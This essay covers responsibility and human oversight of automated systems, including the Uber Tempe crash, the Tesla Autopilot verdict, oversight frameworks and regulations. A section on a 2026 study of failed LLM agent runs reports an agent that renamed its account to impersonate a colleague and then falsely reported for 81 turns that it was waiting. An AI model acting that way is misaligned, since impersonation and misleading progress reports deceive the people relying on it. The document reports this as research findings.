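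The comparison isn't entirely fair to the synthetic pilot, because somebody else on the team had the information missing from a broken display, but nobody else could fly the aircraft. The teams may therefore have had trouble recovering because they had no substitute for the pilot, whatever they believed about it. This is a reason for designers to give people another way to do what the machine does, or at least a way to stop it. Scores based on messages can also miss cases where somebody notices a problem and says nothing.

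Cooke describes a different measure that detects when a whole team changes how it works. Researchers calculate the entropy, or unpredictability, of who talks to whom, and look for sudden changes after a failure. They have tried this in a simulated space operation with several crews, robots and delayed communications. The measure can show that a team has reorganised itself, but not whether the new arrangement is effective.

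### Restoring a software agent

Software agents often fail silently. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports on 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. The original error typically occurred about 18% of the way through a run, and the typical delay before it became visible was 67% of the run's length. In 72% of the runs, the agents received information that contradicted the error before the failure. In 88% of those runs, or 63% of all runs, no agent acted on it.

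In one run, an agent had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where some files were. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply.

Wang and colleagues judged that saving the agent's state regularly and restoring an earlier version when something went wrong would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault was in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again. Restoring the agent also does not undo its effects on the outside world. The account would still be called "Alex Turner", and the agent might repeat a payment it had already made. Ordinary software can prevent such repeats by giving each request a unique key, so that the receiving system ignores duplicates. But an agent rewrites its request each time, so the key may no longer match.

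A language model classified all the runs. For 88 of them, the researchers could compare its answers with people's earlier judgements of the decisive mistake. In 37 of these, the model placed the origin of the error before the step people had identified. A problem was flagged in 31% of the runs, but no response removed the error. The sample contained only failures, which excludes runs in which an agent caught its mistake and finished the job, so the figures cannot show how often agents recover.

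The researchers' recommendations include having an independent judge read the evidence the agents ignored and having agents recheck their beliefs against the outside world. When an action has outside effects, the system around the agent should also keep its own record of what has already happened, so that a restored agent does not repeat the action. Somebody can then reverse or compensate for each effect, for example by renaming an account or refunding a payment. If nobody can reverse an action, such as deleting the only copy of a file, the check has to happen before the agent acts.

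## Who is responsible when there was little time to act

When recovery fails and somebody dies, people ask who was responsible. The question can have several correct answers at once, because the word has several meanings. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, distinguish four. Suppose a fighter pilot has a few seconds to approve an uncrewed aircraft's request to fire, and the missile destroys a friendly aircraft that the software had labelled "hostile":

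| Kind of responsibility | Question | Answer in this case |
|---|---|---|
| Role | Whose duty was it? | The pilot's, because the air force gave pilots the job of approving shots |
| Causal | Who or what made a difference? | The pilot, the software, and whoever left the age of the identification off the display |
| Moral | Who deserves blame? | It depends on what each person could have known and done |
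| Legal | Whom can a court punish or order to pay? | It depends on the country, and may include people who deserve no blame |

The law may hold a person fully responsible for an outcome they had little influence over. This can happen when an organisation gives somebody a duty without the authority to carry it out, which Douer and Meyer describe as a "double bind". It can also happen when a person has full authority on paper but makes almost no difference because the machine is much better informed.

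### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car that Uber was developing to drive itself killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez sat behind the wheel as the safety operator, whose job was to watch the road and take over if necessary. The NTSB reconstructed the last seconds:

| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
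| 5.6 | The car detects Herzberg, but its software keeps changing its mind about what she is |
| 1.2 | The software recognises that a collision is coming and begins a one-second delay before acting |
| 0.2 | The car sounds an alert and begins to slow down |
| 0.02 | Vasquez takes the wheel |

Uber had added the delay so that false alarms would not make the car brake hard. Each time the software reclassified Herzberg, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not predict her path. Its designers had not accounted for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while the computer was driving, and had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one.

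Nobody could have responded to the alert in time. Even drivers who have to monitor the road need about 1.6 seconds to take over, so the ratio of time required to time available was about 8. But Vasquez's job was to watch the road even when there was no alert. The NTSB found that Vasquez had spent about a third of the trip looking down at a phone streaming a television show, and Tempe police concluded that an attentive driver could have stopped.

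The NTSB gave the operator's distraction as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its operators, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. In 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, which had settled with Herzberg's family within weeks of the crash. In 2020 a grand jury charged the operator, Vasquez, with negligent homicide. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and the judge imposed three years of supervised probation.

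### Blaming the nearest person

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for situations in which a person with limited control absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. The name refers to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish's examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, after which much of the public criticism fell on the crews.

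The Tempe prosecution fits the pattern in that only the person nearest to the crash became a defendant. But Vasquez had more control than the term suggests and could have prevented the crash by watching the road, so she could be both a convenient target and at fault. Criminal law may also partly explain why no one else was charged, since it is easier to prove that one driver was looking at a phone than that one manager was criminally careless about a decision many people shared.

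Some evidence suggests that people judge humans more harshly than machines. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) describes experiments with stories about hacking bank accounts. When the AI gave the instructions and a person carried them out, participants judged the person to be more of a cause, and more blameworthy, than the AI. The person in these stories knowingly commits a crime, so the results may not apply to an operator who misses a warning.

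### How design decides what an operator can answer for

The case for holding designers responsible can be set out as an argument:

1. A person answers for an outcome only if they could know of the danger, could act in time and had the authority to act.
2. Designers settle much of all three.
3. The more a machine does by itself, the more its designers settle in advance and the less they leave to the operator.

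According to this argument, as a machine becomes more autonomous, responsibility shifts towards the people who design and deploy it. In the wingman example, designers choose whether the display shows how old an identification is, how many seconds the pilot has to act, and whether the pilot can call back a drone after approving its attack.

One objection to the first premise is that **operators accept the role knowingly**. A drunk driver may be unable to brake in time but is still responsible for the crash because of the earlier decision to drink. This is a good objection, and the premise needs an exception for people who lost the ability to know or act through their own fault. That exception would cover a safety operator who watches a television show.

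A pilot's agreement to supervise eight drones is a weak reason to blame them for missing one of eight simultaneous requests, because agreeing to a task does not make it possible. Operators also can't knowingly accept a risk if only the manufacturer knows how often the software is wrong, or if nobody has told them how hard it is to keep watching a machine that almost never fails. A practical test is whether most well-trained colleagues would have caught the problem in the same position with the same information. If not, blaming the operator is unfair and unlikely to prevent the next accident.

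Another reply is that commanders stay answerable whatever the designers did. Designers do not decide whether to send drones into airspace crowded with friendly aircraft, and they did not decide to put the Patriot battery that shot down the Tornado into service before its communications equipment had arrived. The second premise therefore needs to include the people who buy, staff and deploy a system.

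A commander can answer only for what they could know and change. If the manufacturer overstated how well its software identifies aircraft, a commander who relied on that figure may have done nothing wrong. Commanders can still have a duty to explain what happened, put it right and perhaps resign. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) gives an example from banking. In 2011 the Swiss bank UBS lost more than $2 billion through one trader's unauthorised deals, and its chief executive resigned after an inquiry found that the bank had not acted on a warning from its own risk systems. Douer and Meyer ask whether the resignation was justified, since such systems produce many false alarms. The duties of the role may have justified it even if the chief executive deserved little moral blame.

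A third reply is that people can share responsibility without diluting it. The argument's conclusion wrongly treats moral responsibility as a fixed amount, so that any responsibility the designer gains, the operator must lose. If a pilot approves a shot without looking at a display that would have been misleading anyway, both the pilot and the display's designers were careless. A bad design reduces the operator's blame only to the extent that it took away their chance to do better.

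Sharing a duty can still weaken it in practice. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) examined a hiring system with two designated overseers and found a risk that responsibility would be spread between them, presumably because each could assume the other was checking. Several people can be fully responsible for a failure, but each task needs one person who knows beforehand that it is theirs.

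The third premise is also too simple. Greater autonomy shifts responsibility towards designers when it takes time, information or authority away from the operator. This often happens under time pressure, but it doesn't have to. If a plant's automation reacts to a fault by bringing the process to a safe state, the operator may have ten minutes instead of ten seconds to decide what to do next. The operator can then be held responsible for more, even though the machine is doing more.

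### When nobody seems to have had control

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn create a **responsibility gap**. Their behaviour depends on what they have learned, so the manufacturer may be unable to predict it and the operator unable to control it. If fair blame requires control, nobody can fairly be blamed for what such a machine does.

A moral crumple zone arises when the blame falls on somebody who had too little control to deserve all of it. A responsibility gap, where nobody had enough control to deserve the blame, can lead to one, because people who want somebody to blame may settle for the operator.

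The main objection to Matthias is that people can foresee that a system will be unpredictable. A company that knows it cannot predict what its software will do in fog can refuse to let the software run in fog. It is therefore responsible for releasing the software, even if it could not have predicted the particular mistake.

This answer only partly closes the gap. A company may test thoroughly, set sensible limits and still cause a death through an error nobody had reason to expect. The law can still make the company or its insurer pay the victims, but this settles only legal responsibility and leaves the moral question open. Most of the aviation and defence accidents described so far do not raise this problem, because people wrote the rules that the original 737 MAX software and the Patriot followed.

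### Meaningful human control

The demand for **meaningful human control** is meant to prevent such gaps by requiring that a person can understand and influence a machine's action enough to answer for it. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) traces the term to a 2013 report on British weapons by the campaign group Article 36. By 2014 it was central to United Nations talks on autonomous weapons. Governments broadly like the idea but have not agreed on a definition, and the United States has criticised it as subjective and vague.

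In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions, based on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's work on moral responsibility. Fischer and Ravizza held that people are responsible for an action if it comes from a process that responds to reasons, and if that process is their own. Applied to machines, this means that:

- the system has to respond to the relevant reasons of the people it serves, and to changes in those reasons
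- at least one person involved in designing or using it has to understand what it can do and accept responsibility for it.

People can have control over a system without operating it at the time. The F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system arguably meets both conditions for human control even when the pilot is unconscious. It pulls up when pilots would want it to and otherwise stays out of their way, and its engineers understood its effects because they had measured pilots' preferences. When work is too fast for people, they can therefore exercise control beforehand.

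Opponents of autonomous weapons may find that too permissive, since an engineer far from the battle might count as the person in control. Liu and Xu also cite a definition that puts more weight on the moment of use and requires that people be able to make informed choices in time to influence the system. The Patriot crew that fired on the Tornado could influence the system but had too little information to make an informed choice, so their approval was human control only in a formal sense.

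### What an overseer needs

Gaube and colleagues offer a more practical test. Their framework, which grew out of a 2025 seminar of researchers from several disciplines, divides oversight into monitoring and intervening. Monitoring requires the right information, the ability to notice it and the ability to interpret it. Intervening requires a person who is able to act and an action that is feasible in the situation. For the pilot approving a shot, a design team could ask:

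| What the overseer needs | Question for the design team |
|---|---|
| Available information | Does the radio link carry the age of each identification? |
| Detection | Will the pilot notice that an identification is old while also flying the fighter? |
| Interpretation | Will the pilot realise that the label may now belong to a different aircraft? |
| Capability | Does the pilot have the authority, skill and willingness to refuse, and know who else is checking? |
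| Feasibility | Can the pilot refuse before the drone fires, without creating a worse danger? |

The overseer needs all five, so small weaknesses add up. Suppose each is in place for 90% of bad requests, and they fail independently of each other. The pilot can then stop only:

- 0.9⁵ = 0.59, or 59% of them

It is easy to overlook whether people are willing to use the authority they have. A pilot may have the authority to refuse a shot, but has a strong reason not to refuse if the commander complains about every missed target. Gaube and colleagues describe a similar problem with productivity targets that reward people for accepting a machine's output quickly.

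They also distinguish three kinds of oversight by timescale. In real-time oversight, people correct single outputs as they appear. In systemic oversight, developers look for patterns over days or weeks and change the system. In compliance oversight, officials enforce rules and contracts. If pilots have too little time to catch bad requests, the air force can still have somebody review the recordings after each mission and suspend a function that makes too many mistakes, though this only protects people on later missions.

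Gaube and colleagues applied a template based on the framework to four cases, including air traffic control and automatic insulin delivery, and found unclear duties and hidden dependencies. They have not tested whether organisations that use the template have fewer accidents. The framework also does not specify how many seconds or how much information is enough, so users must make that difficult judgement themselves.

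### Measuring how much difference a person makes

Douer and Meyer propose a number for causal responsibility. It uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty. For a yes-or-no decision where "yes" has probability *p*, the entropy in bits is:

- −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)

This is 1 when both answers are equally likely and 0 when the answer is certain. If *Y* is the machine's output and *Z* is the final outcome, then a person's responsibility is the uncertainty left in the outcome for somebody who already knows the machine's output, divided by the total uncertainty in the outcome:

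- responsibility = H(*Z* | *Y*) ÷ H(*Z*)

Suppose the software recommends firing in half of all cases, and the pilot departs from its recommendation 5% of the time, equally often in each direction. The pilot then fires in half of all cases, so the total uncertainty is 1 bit. The uncertainty left once somebody knows the recommendation is:

- −0.05 log₂ 0.05 − 0.95 log₂ 0.95 = 0.22 + 0.07 = 0.29

The pilot's score is therefore 0.29 ÷ 1 = 0.29. Other rates of departure give:

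| How often the person departs from the machine | Responsibility score |
|---|---|
| Never | 0 |
| 1% | 0.08 |
| 5% | 0.29 |
| 20% | 0.72 |
| 50% | 1 |

Douer and Meyer predicted responsibility scores for systems that do not exist yet by modelling a person and a machine that each have their own imperfect evidence about whether something is a target. They assumed that the person combines the two sources as well as possible. If the person and the machine's designers value the possible outcomes alike, the person's score falls below 0.2 when the machine is more than twice as good at telling targets from other objects, and is close to 0 when it is more than three times as good. A sensible person follows a much better machine, so keeping somebody in the loop may change very little. People contribute more when they have information the machine lacks, or when they weigh mistakes differently from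 its designers.

Two laboratory experiments in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) supported the predictions. People classified items with the help of systems of varying quality. The predicted responsibility scores correlated strongly with the scores calculated from people's behaviour and with how responsible they felt. The main exception was people who were poor at the task, who relied too little on a much better system and so took on more responsibility than was good for the result.

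The measure has a serious weakness as a guide to blame, because it counts departures from the software's recommendations whether or not they were right. Suppose two pilots use software that is wrong in 1% of cases. One checks every recommendation carefully and overrules exactly the wrong ones. The other means to approve everything without looking, but presses the wrong button 1% of the time. Both score 0.08, yet over 1,000 decisions the careful pilot makes no mistakes and the careless one makes about 20. Somebody who ignored the software and tossed a coin would score 1, the maximum.

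Douer and Meyer (2023) partly answer this objection with two measures for a single past event. One estimates how much of the information behind the decision came from the person, and the other how reasonable the decision was. In their example, a machine reports a signal, and its evidence alone gives a 72% probability that a signal is present. The person's own observation gives 1%. Combined, the two give 8%, so the person rejects the alarm, but the alarm was correct. The person supplied 79% of the information, and the decision was entirely reasonable despite the bad result.

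If the person's own evidence agrees exactly with the machine's, this measure gives the person a share of 0.5, so a careful checker who rightly agrees gets substantial credit. But an investigator has to know what the person saw and how strongly it pointed one way, and evidence of this may not exist after a decision made in a few seconds. *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) instead compares an action with an alternative and takes account of what each party could know. This is closer to how people ordinarily think about blame, but it requires a trustworthy model of what would have happened otherwise.

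The original measure also leaves out time. Douer and Meyer note that it can give the same score to a system that fires only if a person approves and to one that fires unless a person objects. With unlimited time, the two may well be equivalent. But if the pilot is busy evading a missile and does nothing, only the second system fires.

The score is most useful to designers as a warning. If pilots score 0.08 in a simulation, they are changing few of the machine's decisions, and the team needs to find out whether they are checking carefully or approving everything. The team could test this by including some wrong recommendations in the simulation.

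### The Tesla verdict in Florida

In August 2025, a Miami jury had to divide responsibility for a crash between a driver and a manufacturer. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo using Autopilot, which steers and controls speed while the driver supervises. According to Insurance Journal (2026), McGee dropped his phone and bent down to look for it, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph. It hit a parked SUV with two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

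The jury found Autopilot defective and awarded $329 million in all, as Law360 reported. It put 67% of the fault on McGee, who had already settled with the victims' side, and 33% on Tesla. Tesla's share of the money was:

- compensation: 33% of $129 million = $43 million
- punitive damages, against Tesla alone: $200 million
- total: $243 million

Tesla was a third at fault but owed almost three quarters of the award, because punitive damages are meant to punish and deter rather than to divide a loss according to fault.

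The plaintiffs argued that the car should have had a geographical limit that would have prevented Autopilot from operating on that road, a camera to check that the driver was watching, and automatic braking for hazards outside the car's lane. These features concern where Autopilot was allowed to operate, whether the driver would notice the danger, and what the car could still do in time if he did not.

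The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Amicus Brief Benavides v. Tesla Inc. Eleventh Circuit* (2026), filed with other business groups in support of Tesla, gives the opposing case. The groups argue that McGee overrode the system by pressing the accelerator, and that drivers knew they had to watch the road. They add that none of the three features was standard in 2019, and that the plaintiffs identified no car of that year that would have prevented the crash. They also argue that braking for objects beside the road would cause false stops, and cars behind might hit the braking car. They warn that verdicts like this will make manufacturers abandon features that save lives.

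The point about false stops describes a real trade-off, which Uber's engineers also faced, but it does not apply to the camera or the geographical limit. General Motors had been selling a system with both since 2017, so they were possible in 2019, if uncommon. Tesla's strongest point is that McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which supports giving him most of the fault, as the jury did. But a manufacturer can foresee that people will stop paying attention to a car that steers itself.

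In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, and Tesla appealed. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that the company did nothing reprehensible enough to deserve punishment. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia also want the court to throw out the judgment, or at least limit punitive damages to three times the compensation. The limit would reduce punitive damages to about $128 million and the total to about $170 million. The appeal was still pending in August 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v Tesla Inc* (2026). Tesla has since settled another lawsuit over a death involving Autopilot, according to Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit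 Over Autopilot Death* (2026).

The case also shows that a manufacturer may control the evidence about who did what. According to Electrek, Tesla told the plaintiffs that certain crash data did not exist, but an outside researcher recovered the data. Electrek also reported that the judge penalised the company for "willful" and "deliberate" violations. An operator who had only seconds to act may depend on such records to show what the machine displayed and when. At the concept stage, a buyer can require that the system keep these records and that investigators be able to read them without the manufacturer's help.

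### Three sets of rules

Legislators and defence officials have divided responsibility in different ways:

| | UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | EU AI Act, Article 14 | US Defense Department Directive 3000.09 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Vehicles that the government has authorised as self-driving | AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk | Weapons with autonomous functions |
| What the design must provide | Enough warning before a handover, and a safe response if nobody takes over | Ways for people to understand, override and stop the system | Appropriate human judgement over the use of force |
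| Who answers for what | A company for how the vehicle drives itself; the person in the driving seat after a handover | The provider for building in oversight; the organisation using the system for assigning capable people | Commanders and operators for lawful use; senior officials for approving certain weapons |

The British Act follows the argument about design most closely. While an authorised car is driving itself, the person in the driving seat, called the user-in-charge, generally cannot be prosecuted for the way it drives. Instead, a company that has accepted responsibility for the car answers to the regulator, and it commits an offence if it withholds safety information from the regulator or provides false safety information. If the car requests a handover, the user becomes responsible again once the warning period ends. In 2025 the government said it aimed to bring the Act fully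 into force in the second half of 2027.

The immunity applies only if the system counts as self-driving. A system like Autopilot does not, because it requires constant supervision. The driver therefore remains responsible for everything the car does, even though people are bad at supervising a machine all the time. The Act does make it an offence to market such a system in a way that could mislead people into thinking that the car drives itself.

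Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers most of what an overseer needs. It requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, notice problems, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard it, and stop the system. A separate article requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither article sets a minimum time for a decision, so a provider could supply a stop button that nobody can reach in time and still argue that it has complied.

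Article 14 also applies to fewer systems than its wording suggests. The Act classes AI as high-risk when it serves as a safety component in supplying electricity, gas or water, so Article 14 covers some control rooms. The Act excludes military systems and leaves cars and civil aircraft mainly to their own safety laws. The 2024 text applied Article 14 to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing this to as late as 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI built into products already covered by their own safety rules. A provider should check the latest consolidated text for the date for its system.

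The January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 requires weapons to allow commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each shot, so a commander can exercise judgment earlier, when deciding where, when and against what to use the weapon. The directive also calls for realistic testing and for controls that trained operators can readily understand.

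Senior officials must approve many autonomous weapons before formal development begins and again before fielding. The first review is early enough to change the concept, although the time people will need is mostly an estimate at that stage. Weapons that engage only targets an operator has selected are generally exempt from review. A drone that waits for the pilot's approval would probably qualify for this exemption, even if the pilot has two seconds to decide and no way to check the target. An approval button that adds almost no protection could therefore exempt the weapon from a review that might have found the problem.
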